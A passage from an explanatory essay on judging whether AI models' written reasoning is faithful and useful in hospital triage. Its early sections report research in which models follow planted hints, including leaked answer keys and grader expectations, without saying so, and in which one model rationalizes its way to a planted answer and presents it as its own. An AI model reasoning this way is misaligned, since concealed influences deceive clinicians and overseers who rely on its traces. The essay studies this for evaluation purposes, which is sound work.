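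*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same design to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 10,276 cases, a hint given in words moved a model to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models did not acknowledge hints reliably more often. The rate varied considerably with the type of hint and the method of judging the traces.

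| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

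The keyword method counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly double the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader criterion account for the difference. A published faithfulness rate is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would behave with a hospital's records.

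A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that followed them. This is a problem for a hospital that buys a commercial model, because it may never see the full trace. According to the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI has not revealed raw traces since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

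The problem persists in newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts. For every model, the rate of following a simple hint without mentioning it was higher than the rate of choosing the same answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

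Dhoot and colleagues also compared successive training stages of OLMo-3, whose developers release the intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the model often derived the right answer in its trace, noted that the planted one was different, and openly adopted the planted one anyway. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to rework the problem in its trace until it reached the planted answer, then present the result as its own. A grader who checked only whether the argument was coherent would probably score the second kind of trace higher, though it is less faithful.

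In a hospital, a misleading cue is as likely to come from a referral letter as from the person using the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool. When an answer followed the preference, every model's trace was less likely to state the decision to follow it if the cue came from the tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces were also less likely to state the decision if the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. This measure is stricter than Young's because mentioning the preference and arguing for it does not count as stating the decision.

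All these experiments detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant. A trace that acknowledges the hint may still omit something else.

### Editing the trace

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace causes the answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. The effect on Claude models' answers varied substantially from task to task.

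Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, applied the same idea to individual steps. They slightly alter the numbers in one step and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the earlier numbers altered too, to see whether the step can support the answer without them. Their *True-Thinking Score* averages the two changes and ignores their signs:

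TTS = ½(|N| + |S|),

where N is the change with the earlier steps intact and S is the change with the earlier steps altered. Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 90 to 60 per cent in the first test and from 40 to 20 per cent in the second. The step's score is then ½(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.25.

Most steps score far lower. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 per cent of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues could delete the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. The low-scoring steps included some in which the model appeared to check its own work. A low score does not prove that such a check was fake, since a person's check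 also changes nothing when it confirms a correct result. But if a rubric awards marks for checking, the hospital would be wrong to assume that every check it rewards could have caught an error.

Other edits have much larger effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers chose questions to which three models almost always gave an answer containing a particular element. Inserting a hint into the trace lowered the share of such answers, which had been over 99 per cent, by 73 to 92 percentage points.

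Models therefore use what is in their traces, but they may also ignore inserted text, even when it is the correct solution. In early runs for *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a model given an inserted hint either stopped reasoning at once or began its next paragraph with a word such as "But" and returned to its own line of thought. Because a model may discard inserted text in this way, an answer that stays the same after an edit is only weak evidence that the trace had no effect. A changed answer shows that the trace can affect the answer, but not that the model's unedited trace produced the original one.

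### Traces without meaning

Some researchers doubt that the meaning of a reasoning trace matters at all. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. The words may help the model reach an answer without describing how it got there.

His group tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained small models from scratch on mazes, their solutions, and traces of A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest estimated total path length. Each step of A\* has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a trace is valid. They then trained other models on the same mazes and correct solutions but shuffled the traces so that each described a different maze.

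On one type of maze, a model trained on solutions alone found a correct path 10.0 per cent of the time. Training with the correct traces raised this to 79.9 per cent, and training with the shuffled traces raised it to 83.3 per cent, although none of the traces produced after shuffled training was valid. Another pair of models was tested on a type of maze that was not in their training data. The one trained on shuffled traces scored 95.4 per cent, and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1 per cent. Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid traces either. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data, one model produced a valid trace for only about half of its correct paths.

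These results show that a trace can improve answers without describing a method that would produce them, but not that a model trained on meaningful traces is unaffected by their meaning. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, whereas commercial models are trained on vast amounts of human writing. However, the team got broadly similar results when it fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training traces. In line with this, models trained on a mixture of correct and shuffled traces could do worse than models trained on either kind alone.

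As Quanta Magazine recounts, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, could work in place of a readable trace. The effect is smaller in large models. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a task called 2-fact addition from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent. The filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more computation before it answers. Some of the benefit of an ordinary trace may come from this extra computation, which a grader cannot read.

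Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that earlier Apple findings that cast doubt on AI reasoning came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 do not have. His objection concerns how well models solve problems and leaves open whether their written reasoning is faithful. Among the eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest excess of unmentioned hint-following.

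### When the task requires written steps

Some traces should be more informative than others. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one *forward pass*, a run through a fixed number of layers of computation. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass cannot in general carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. The model can, however, write down a partial result and use it in later passes. In an idealized version of the architecture, a model that can write t steps can carry out any computation of t steps. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than one pass allows, the trace cannot be only a justification of an answer the model already had.

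Scott Emmons and colleagues applied this argument to hints in 2025, using Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test more widely. They planted a calculation that gave the answer, rather than the answer itself. One such calculation was to convert letters to numbers, add them and take the remainder after division by four. For most models, the rate of following the hint without showing the calculation fell close to the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its traces almost always showed the working. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the result, that models may be less inclined to follow a hint once they have to work it out in writing.

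Whether a trace is necessary depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and colleagues measure necessity as a model's accuracy with a trace minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. On hints that involved multiplying large numbers, the trace raised accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The hospital would need to run the same comparison with its own model and cases. If the model assigns the same categories without first writing a differential, the differential may be only a justification.

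A necessary trace can still leave out an important influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models up to 22 facts about a patient and asked them to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They then removed one fact and compared the results. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. If p₁ is the probability of a correct diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the probability without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

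R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For example, if including the patient's sex raises the probability of a correct diagnosis from 40 to 50 per cent, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. For the model Qwen3-8B, the measured share was at least 19 per cent for sex and 24 per cent for an entry about the thyroid drug thyroxine, but its traces almost never used either fact as a reason. Here the hidden influence made correct diagnoses more common, but a harmful influence could go unmentioned in the same way.

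Bürger and colleagues then added the missing fact only at the point where the trace had reached an answer, and left the trace unchanged. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the writing of the trace, which helped cause the answer even though it did not include one of the grounds for it.

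The reliability of a written trace therefore depends on whether the model needs written steps to handle the particular factor an evaluator cares about. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when handling the factor takes enough consecutive steps, provided that developers have not trained the model against a monitor. Calculating a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function might take enough steps, but a slight bias caused by the patient's sex would need none of its own. The experiments used models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the size of the problem in the largest models is still unknown.

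### Inferring the process from patterns of answers

An evaluator can also ignore the trace and study how a model's answers vary across related cases. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with a simple rule: if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carl, then Amy is in front of Carl. A program generates a line of n people and lists the n − 1 comparisons between neighbours in random order. The model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The program then generates a second version with the same answer, rewording some of the sentences (“Amy is in front of Bob” becomes “Bob is behind Amy”) and shuffling them again. The lines range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of questions at each length. To count as competent, a model must answer both versions correctly across the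 whole range.

For each length, Jiang and Zhai report the share of pairs in which both answers are right (R), both are wrong (D), or exactly one is right (U). Average accuracy is R + U/2, and consistency, the share of pairs whose answers agree, is R + D. For GPT-4.1, average accuracy alone leaves out much of the information in these shares.

| People in line | Average accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | One right |
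|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,024 | 73.1% | 56.8% | 10.5% | 32.7% |

GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9 per cent of pairs of original and rewritten questions. Its overall scores were still similar, at 70.0 per cent on the original questions and 72.0 per cent on the rewritten ones, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original questions from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent. It answered "yes" 78 per cent of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. The same change raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, so a ranking of models based on one vocabulary might not hold for another.

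These models answered with little or no written reasoning. When GPT-5.4 could reason at length, its consistency on lines of up to 1,024 people rose from 79.2 to 99.4 per cent. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94.0 per cent of the original questions right but only 65.0 per cent of the rewritten ones. That test also presented the comparisons differently, so the length of the line may not fully explain the result. Few roles require keeping track of 2,048 people, so the improvement with reasoning is probably the more important result for most purposes.

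An inconsistent pair of answers is strong evidence that a model does not apply the rule reliably, however good its written reasoning looks. It does not show whether the model misread the sentences or drew the wrong conclusion from them. Consistent success supports a claim only about the range tested, and it may come from a shortcut. Because the question always concerns the two ends of the line, the single sentence "Amy is in front of Bob" is enough to show that Amy is at the front. Jiang and Zhai point out that a model could therefore answer every question correctly without linking the comparisons.

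The answers also have to be correct as well as consistent, since two answers can agree by chance. When Jiang and Zhai disabled some internal components of Qwen3-8B, its consistency rose from 81.0 to 93.0 per cent while its accuracy fell on both versions of the questions. Training can produce a similarly misleading result. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B scored 100 per cent on the relations they were trained on but were hardly more consistent than before on "in front of" and "behind", which were left out of the training. An evaluator therefore needs wordings that the developer did not use in training.

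Evaluators can check the reasoning steps for consistency as well as the answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking formal proofs. Models often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. A faulty step may therefore be a slip rather than a sign that the model can't apply the rule, and a single trace isn't enough to tell which.

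The hospital could test its triage model in a similar way, by reordering or rephrasing the findings in each case. This would be harder than it was for Jiang and Zhai, whose program guarantees that both versions have the same answer. "Chest tightness" and "chest pain" may mean different things to a doctor, so clinicians would have to confirm that each pair is equivalent. The hospital should also change facts that ought to alter the category, since a model that ignored the findings would pass every consistency test. To learn whether the nurse's guess decided the category of the man with chest pain, the hospital could delete the guess and run the case again several times. If the category changes, the guess mattered, even if the trace contains a different reason. If the category stays the same, the hospital has ruled out the guess as the explanation, but many methods could still produce the same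 answers.

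## Whether sound reasoning leads to good results

Even if the model's written differentials are its real reasoning, better differentials may not lead to better triage. The model can reason soundly about a patient and still choose the wrong category, or reason poorly and choose the right one.

| | Right category | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The model weighs a heart attack against a muscle strain and ranks them correctly | The model reasons well from a note that omits the patient's earlier heart attack |
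| **Poor reasoning** | The model puts every chest pain in category 2, and this patient does have a heart attack | The model overlooks an abnormal heart tracing, and the patient waits three hours |

Sound reasoning and good results don't always occur together, partly because of chance. Sound reasoning from incomplete evidence yields probabilities, so some decisions based on it turn out badly. A model may be right to estimate a patient's risk of an aortic tear at 1 in 200 and send him to the waiting room, even if he turns out to have one.

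A single result is weak evidence about the method behind it. Suppose a sound method finds the right category for 90 per cent of patients and a poor method for 80 per cent. If an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be using either method, one right answer raises the probability that it is using the sound one from 50 to only 53 per cent. If each method is tried on 20 patients, the poor one gets at least as many right as the sound one about a quarter of the time. With 200 patients each, this happens less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

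A larger trial does not help when the inputs are wrong, because the same error can recur across cases. If nurses tend to leave earlier heart attacks out of their notes, a model that reasons correctly from those notes will keep underestimating the risk to those patients. A better process might include asking about them, but a test that supplies all the facts gives the model no reason to ask.

### Script concordance tests

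A script concordance test measures how new information changes a judgement. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, give the example of a 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. The candidate learns that one of his legs is swollen, with dilated veins, and judges how this affects the likelihood of a clot in the lungs. Answers run from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts answers the same question, and a candidate's answer earns

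credit = (experts who chose that answer) / (experts who chose the most popular answer).

If seven of ten experts choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.29 and 0.14 points. A negative answer earns nothing. A candidate who chooses +1 therefore loses most of the credit for judging the evidence slightly weaker than most experts do, despite getting its direction right.

Wan and colleagues also counted how often sound reasoning accompanied answers that earned credit. They had 209 medical students write down their reasons before choosing an answer, and one of the researchers compared those reasons with the experts'. The reasoning was sound for 2,369 of the 2,379 answers that earned full or partial credit and faulty for 312 of the 315 that earned none. However, the questions were simple, and the experts' views set the standard for both the reasoning and the answers. The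 researchers did not check either against what was actually wrong with a patient.

The experts and students did differ on one question, which was whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy more or less appropriate for a man with three days of stomach pain. Most of the experts chose "much less appropriate". Many students assumed that the pain was persistent or recurrent, which would have justified the procedure, and got no credit. The school then rewrote the case to state that the man had never had such pain before.

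In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), Liam McCoy and colleagues tested language models on 750 script concordance questions. The questions came from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

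That preprint covered four models, and the final version, in the journal *NEJM AI*, covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the final version's results. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent. But three other reasoning models, o1-preview (58.2 per cent), DeepSeek R1 (55.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1), scored below the ordinary model GPT-4o (63.9).

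In their review of such tests, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. The scoring heavily penalizes exaggerated answers, so a low score does not always mean that a model misread the evidence. Exaggeration would still matter in triage, where a model that overreacted to one reassuring finding could move a patient too far down the queue.

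Extended thinking brought no clear benefit in newer models either. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used 787 questions of this kind about 194 real emergency cases, with each new finding building on the last. It measured the models' agreement with physicians using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 without extended thinking and 0.676 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the possible diagnoses slightly less well with extended thinking. Two physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6 per cent of the time.

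### Right diagnoses after weak differentials

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each case moves from differential diagnosis through testing to final diagnosis and treatment, and models had to identify every correct option at each stage. Each model worked through every case three times, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

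The models generally did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. In a regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions. The gap looks much larger on the paper's other measure, the share of questions that a model did not get completely right, which was often above 80 per cent for differential questions. Such a strict measure can make moderately good lists look very bad. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰).

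Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open. In a teaching case, the model can recover, because the examination findings and test results arrive at the next stage whatever it put on its first list of possible diagnoses (the differential), and they may be enough to identify the disease. In a hospital, staff might not order the test for a condition that is missing from the list. A high score for final diagnosis on these cases therefore does not show that a model can manage without a good differential.

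The study team switched off optional reasoning settings, so the results may understate what some of the models can do. The cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The study did not compare the models with physicians, so it cannot show whether physicians would have passed the strict rule more often.

### A model ahead of physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and, on emergency cases, its successor o1. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3 per cent of cases and ranked it first in 52 per cent. Several other experiments compared the models with physicians.

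| Test | o1-preview or o1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect marks for written reasoning, 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Median score for management decisions, 5 cases | 89% | 34% |
| Median score for diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 97% | 74% (difference not significant) |
| Correct or very close diagnosis at emergency triage, 76 patients | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
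| The same, on admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

The researchers scored written reasoning on R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for how well a clinician documents a summary of the case, a differential, an explanation and the alternatives. On the same teaching cases, they checked whether the differentials at triage included the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The median proportion included was 92 per cent for o1-preview, which was not significantly higher than for physicians. The model therefore had an almost perfect score for written reasoning but no demonstrable advantage on the part of the task most important for safety. The comparison used only 18 responses from the model, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

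The emergency experiment is the closest to the hospital's question. It used real patients' records from three points in their care, and the doctors who graded the differentials could rarely tell which came from a model. The model's lead over both physicians was largest at triage, when the records held the least information. But the graders scored diagnoses, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. A doctor may recognize that a patient needs to be admitted immediately without knowing the diagnosis.

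### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies tested different processes and gave credit for different things.

| Study | Process | What earned credit | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Revising a judgement after one new finding | Agreeing with an expert panel | Students, residents and attending physicians |
| Rao and colleagues | Working through a case in stages | Choosing the correct options and no others | None |
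| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnosis, management, estimating probabilities and written reasoning | Varied, including naming the correct diagnosis anywhere in a list | Physicians, mostly from earlier studies |

The age of the models cannot explain all of the disagreement. On script concordance questions, o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, yet its successor o1 beat GPT-4o on the emergency cases. One reason may be that the two tests set the right answer differently. Script concordance questions are scored against a panel's answers, so a model that understood the evidence better than the panel would lose credit where it disagreed with them. The emergency experiment used the patient's eventual diagnosis, so a model could earn credit where the physicians had been mistaken.

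Different scoring rules also reward opposite habits. A model that lists ten conditions, one of them correct, does well when the grader looks for the correct diagnosis anywhere in the list. Under the strict rule that Rao and colleagues used, the nine extra conditions could keep it from getting full credit. Neither rule is wrong, because a long list may prevent a missed diagnosis but may also lead to needless tests and give a triage nurse little help in deciding who goes first.

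allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter about the Brodeur study, argues that such rules explain much of the model's lead. The example rubric for the management cases has one question with 22 items about unexplained weight loss, and nothing on that list takes points away for an unnecessary test. A scan of the abdomen earns the same single point as asking whether the patient can afford food. In the diagnostic cases, the model proposed more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". The letter also objects that the physicians' results in most of the experiments came from earlier publications, with different graders. These are good reasons to distrust the size of the gap between 89 and 34 per cent. They have less force against the emergency experiment, in which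 models and physicians worked on the same patients and could list at most five diagnoses.

Scoring answers by a simple count of items can reward padding and hide dangerous omissions. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80 to 90 per cent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4 to 41.7 per cent of those the clinicians considered critical to safety. An unweighted average would have made the models look safer than they were.

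All three main studies tested models that developers have since replaced. Newer models might do better, but better scores on the same tests would not show whether those tests measure reasoning that leads to good triage. To find out, an evaluator needs to compare reasoning scores with triage results.

### Comparing reasoning scores with results

*ER-Reason* allows a rough comparison because it also includes decisions about several thousand emergency visits. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight models at triage, matching the urgency that staff had recorded for 63 per cent of patients. The models' scores for revising their beliefs had a rank correlation of 0.74 with their triage accuracy and 0.45 with their accuracy in naming the broad category of the final diagnosis. Phi-4, a small model, was last on all three measures, and without it the correlations fall to 0.61 and 0.18. Eight models are too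 few for a precise estimate, but the correlations suggest that the same reasoning score can predict one result better than another.

The study also includes a case in which GPT-5.2 with extended thinking reached the correct diagnosis despite revising its beliefs in ways the physicians considered wrong.

A stronger test is to improve the reasoning and see whether the results improve too. Mehandru and colleagues did this by giving the models physicians' explanations of how each finding bore on the possible diagnoses. GPT-5.2 with extended thinking put the correct diagnosis first in 70.1 per cent of cases with no explanations, 85.6 per cent with the explanation for the current step, and 88.1 per cent with all the explanations so far. All eight models improved. This is some of the best evidence that sound reasoning helps, but some of the gain may come from hints, because an explanation of why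 one disease is the least likely also reveals part of the answer.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds. In each round, a model had to find the facts itself by asking for test results and other information, one item at a time, before it gave its diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an overall accuracy of 68.1 per cent.

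The models' written reasoning looked much better than their diagnoses. The researchers applied an adapted R-IDEA scale to 1,008 reasoning traces from the 17 models that provided them in full. Of these traces, 91.1 per cent scored at least 6 out of 10, a threshold that earlier work had proposed for high-quality reasoning, and annotators found a reasoning error in only 8.8 per cent. Yet across all 32 models, fewer than half of the diagnoses were fully correct in either the first or the last round.

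The models' failure to request information explains part of this gap. They obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the third, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. A trace can show good reasoning from the results a model has, even if the model never requested the decisive one. The later rounds also required more exact diagnoses, so a model could lose marks for naming the right disease without its subtype.

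The paper's abstract describes the reasoning scores as decorrelated from accuracy, but its results show a positive correlation of 0.56 between the two across models. That would account for about 31 per cent of the variation in accuracy. There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 8.90 for reasoning but only 56.4 per cent for accuracy. Across the full set of models, accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.69, with the share of available information a model obtained. A high R-IDEA score would give the hospital some reason to prefer one model to another, but a record of what each model asked for might be a better reason.

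A correlation across models may arise because more capable models both write better reasoning and diagnose better. A given model's best-reasoned cases could still be no more likely to be right than its worst, so the hospital would also have to compare cases handled by the same model. If the better-reasoned cases did not turn out better, a nurse could not use the quality of the written reasoning to decide which of the model's categories to trust.

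### People who follow a prescribed method

Intelligence agencies have prescribed methods of reasoning to their analysts for decades, often without testing them. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter the habit of favouring evidence that fits a preferred explanation. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

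Heuer's method can give the wrong answer even when an analyst follows it. Suppose a doctor uses it to choose between a heart attack and a muscle strain, which she considers equally likely at first. The patient is young and his chest is tender, and she marks both facts as inconsistent with a heart attack. A blood test shows damage to the heart muscle, which she marks as inconsistent with a strain. The strain has fewer inconsistencies, so the method favours it. But if each of the first two facts is half as likely with a heart attack as with a strain, and the blood result is 20 times as likely, Bayes' rule gives odds of ½ × ½ × 20, or 5 to 1, in favour of a heart attack (assuming the facts are independent). The method allows for the credibility of evidence, but here all three facts are credible and differ in how strongly they favour one explanation over the other.

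*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 50 analysts. Half were trained in the method and told to use it, and all 50 then evaluated four hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the untrained ones, and their judgements were less consistent. However, 80 per cent of the untrained group arranged the evidence on their own in a table like the one the method uses, while most of the trained group ignored the instruction to count only evidence against a hypothesis. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of teaching the method than about the effect of following it faithfully.

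A second trial, with 191 law students, had the same difficulty, as only about a third of those trained in the method reported using its table. The trained students were no more likely than the untrained ones to look for evidence that might clear a suspect, since both groups already tended to do so. Dhami and colleagues also tested the table's layout on 161 university students and staff. Heuer's layout did not reduce bias, but putting the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did. The layout, which a rubric would probably ignore, made more difference than the use of a table.

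Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suggest that such methods disappoint partly because the instruction to mark evidence as "consistent" does not define the word. One analyst may ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Two people can then fill in the same table correctly under their own interpretations and reach different conclusions. Mandel and Tetlock also object that the method spread through intelligence agencies on the authority of its supporters. When someone proposed an experiment in 2010, Heuer asked, "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?"

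A more exact method had better results. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 trainee analysts problems about a person who belonged to one of two equal-sized groups, A or B. In one problem, the person has a feature shared by 42 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B. People often confuse these figures with the probabilities that the person belongs to each group, and answer 42 and 2 per cent. Those answers cannot be right, because the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

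The training taught the analysts to turn the percentages into numbers of people and draw them as a tree. If there are 50 people in each group, 21 people in group A and one in group B have the feature. The probability that a person with the feature is in group A is therefore 21/22, or about 95 per cent. Excluding three people who had mostly answered 50–50, 54 per cent of the analysts gave pairs of probabilities that added up correctly in all eight problems before the training, and 83 per cent did afterwards. The average sum also moved closer to the correct value, from 0.91 to 0.99.

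This is good evidence that people can learn a reasoning process quickly, though there was no untrained group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is weaker evidence about results. Someone who gave 5 per cent for group A and 95 per cent for group B would be coherent, because the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, but could still be wrong. Mandel could also check the answers against Bayes' rule because he supplied all the figures. An analyst or a triage nurse usually has to estimate the figures first, and may get them wrong.

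### Prescribing a strategy to a model

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on language models by telling the models how to reason. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) did this with logic puzzles, including 2,400 in which a model must work out who is lying and who is telling the truth. They prescribed four strategies, including *supposition following*, in which the model assumes that somebody is truthful and checks whether this leads to a contradiction. In another, *chain construction*, the model builds a sequence of deductions from the statements.

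The instructions changed how the models reasoned but hardly changed their accuracy. Among 100 answers from Phi-4 that the team labelled by hand, the share that used chain construction rose from 12 to 61 per cent when the prompt asked for it, and the share that used supposition following rose from 88 to 99 per cent.

| Strategy in the prompt | Phi-4's accuracy on the truth-teller puzzles |
|---|---|
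| None | 47.2% |
| Supposition following | 45.1% |
| Chain construction | 49.0% |
| Compound reasoning | 47.1% |
| Concatenation | 47.4% |

The pattern was similar for two other small models and a second set of puzzles. Following a prescribed strategy was therefore not enough to improve the results. But the labels recorded only which strategy an answer used. A model that attempts chain construction and makes a false deduction has followed the instruction without reasoning soundly. The experiment therefore does not show that sound reasoning is useless.

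Zhang and colleagues also found that at least one of the four strategies gave Phi-4 the right answer on 82.9 per cent of the truth-teller puzzles. They take this to suggest that models would do much better if they could choose the best strategy for each puzzle. But the figure may partly reflect having four attempts. If the attempts were independent, with the accuracies in the table, at least one would succeed about 92 per cent of the time even if no strategy suited any particular puzzle better than another. Showing that the choice matters would require the four strategies to solve more puzzles between them than four attempts with the same strategy.

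Reasoning is easier to link to results when an experiment separates one decision from everything that follows it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) does this for AI research by separating a model's choice of experiments from the work of carrying them out, and scoring the choice by the results. A persuasive plan gets no credit if its experiments turn out to be uninformative, and a model that chooses well does not lose marks for writing poor code. The hospital could similarly let models choose which questions to ask each patient, while the same nurse collects the answers and the same doctors assign the category. Apart from chance, differences in how well the categories matched patients' needs would then come from the choice of questions.

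## Whether competence carries over from one task to another

Even if the model's differentials are sound and lead to correct diagnoses, the hospital does not know how well the model would rank thirty patients for four beds. A good diagnosis score is also evidence about ranking if clinical reasoning is a single skill that doctors and models apply to every problem, but it is much weaker evidence if clinical reasoning is a collection of separate abilities. Medical educators spent decades looking for such a single skill in people.

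### Patient management problems

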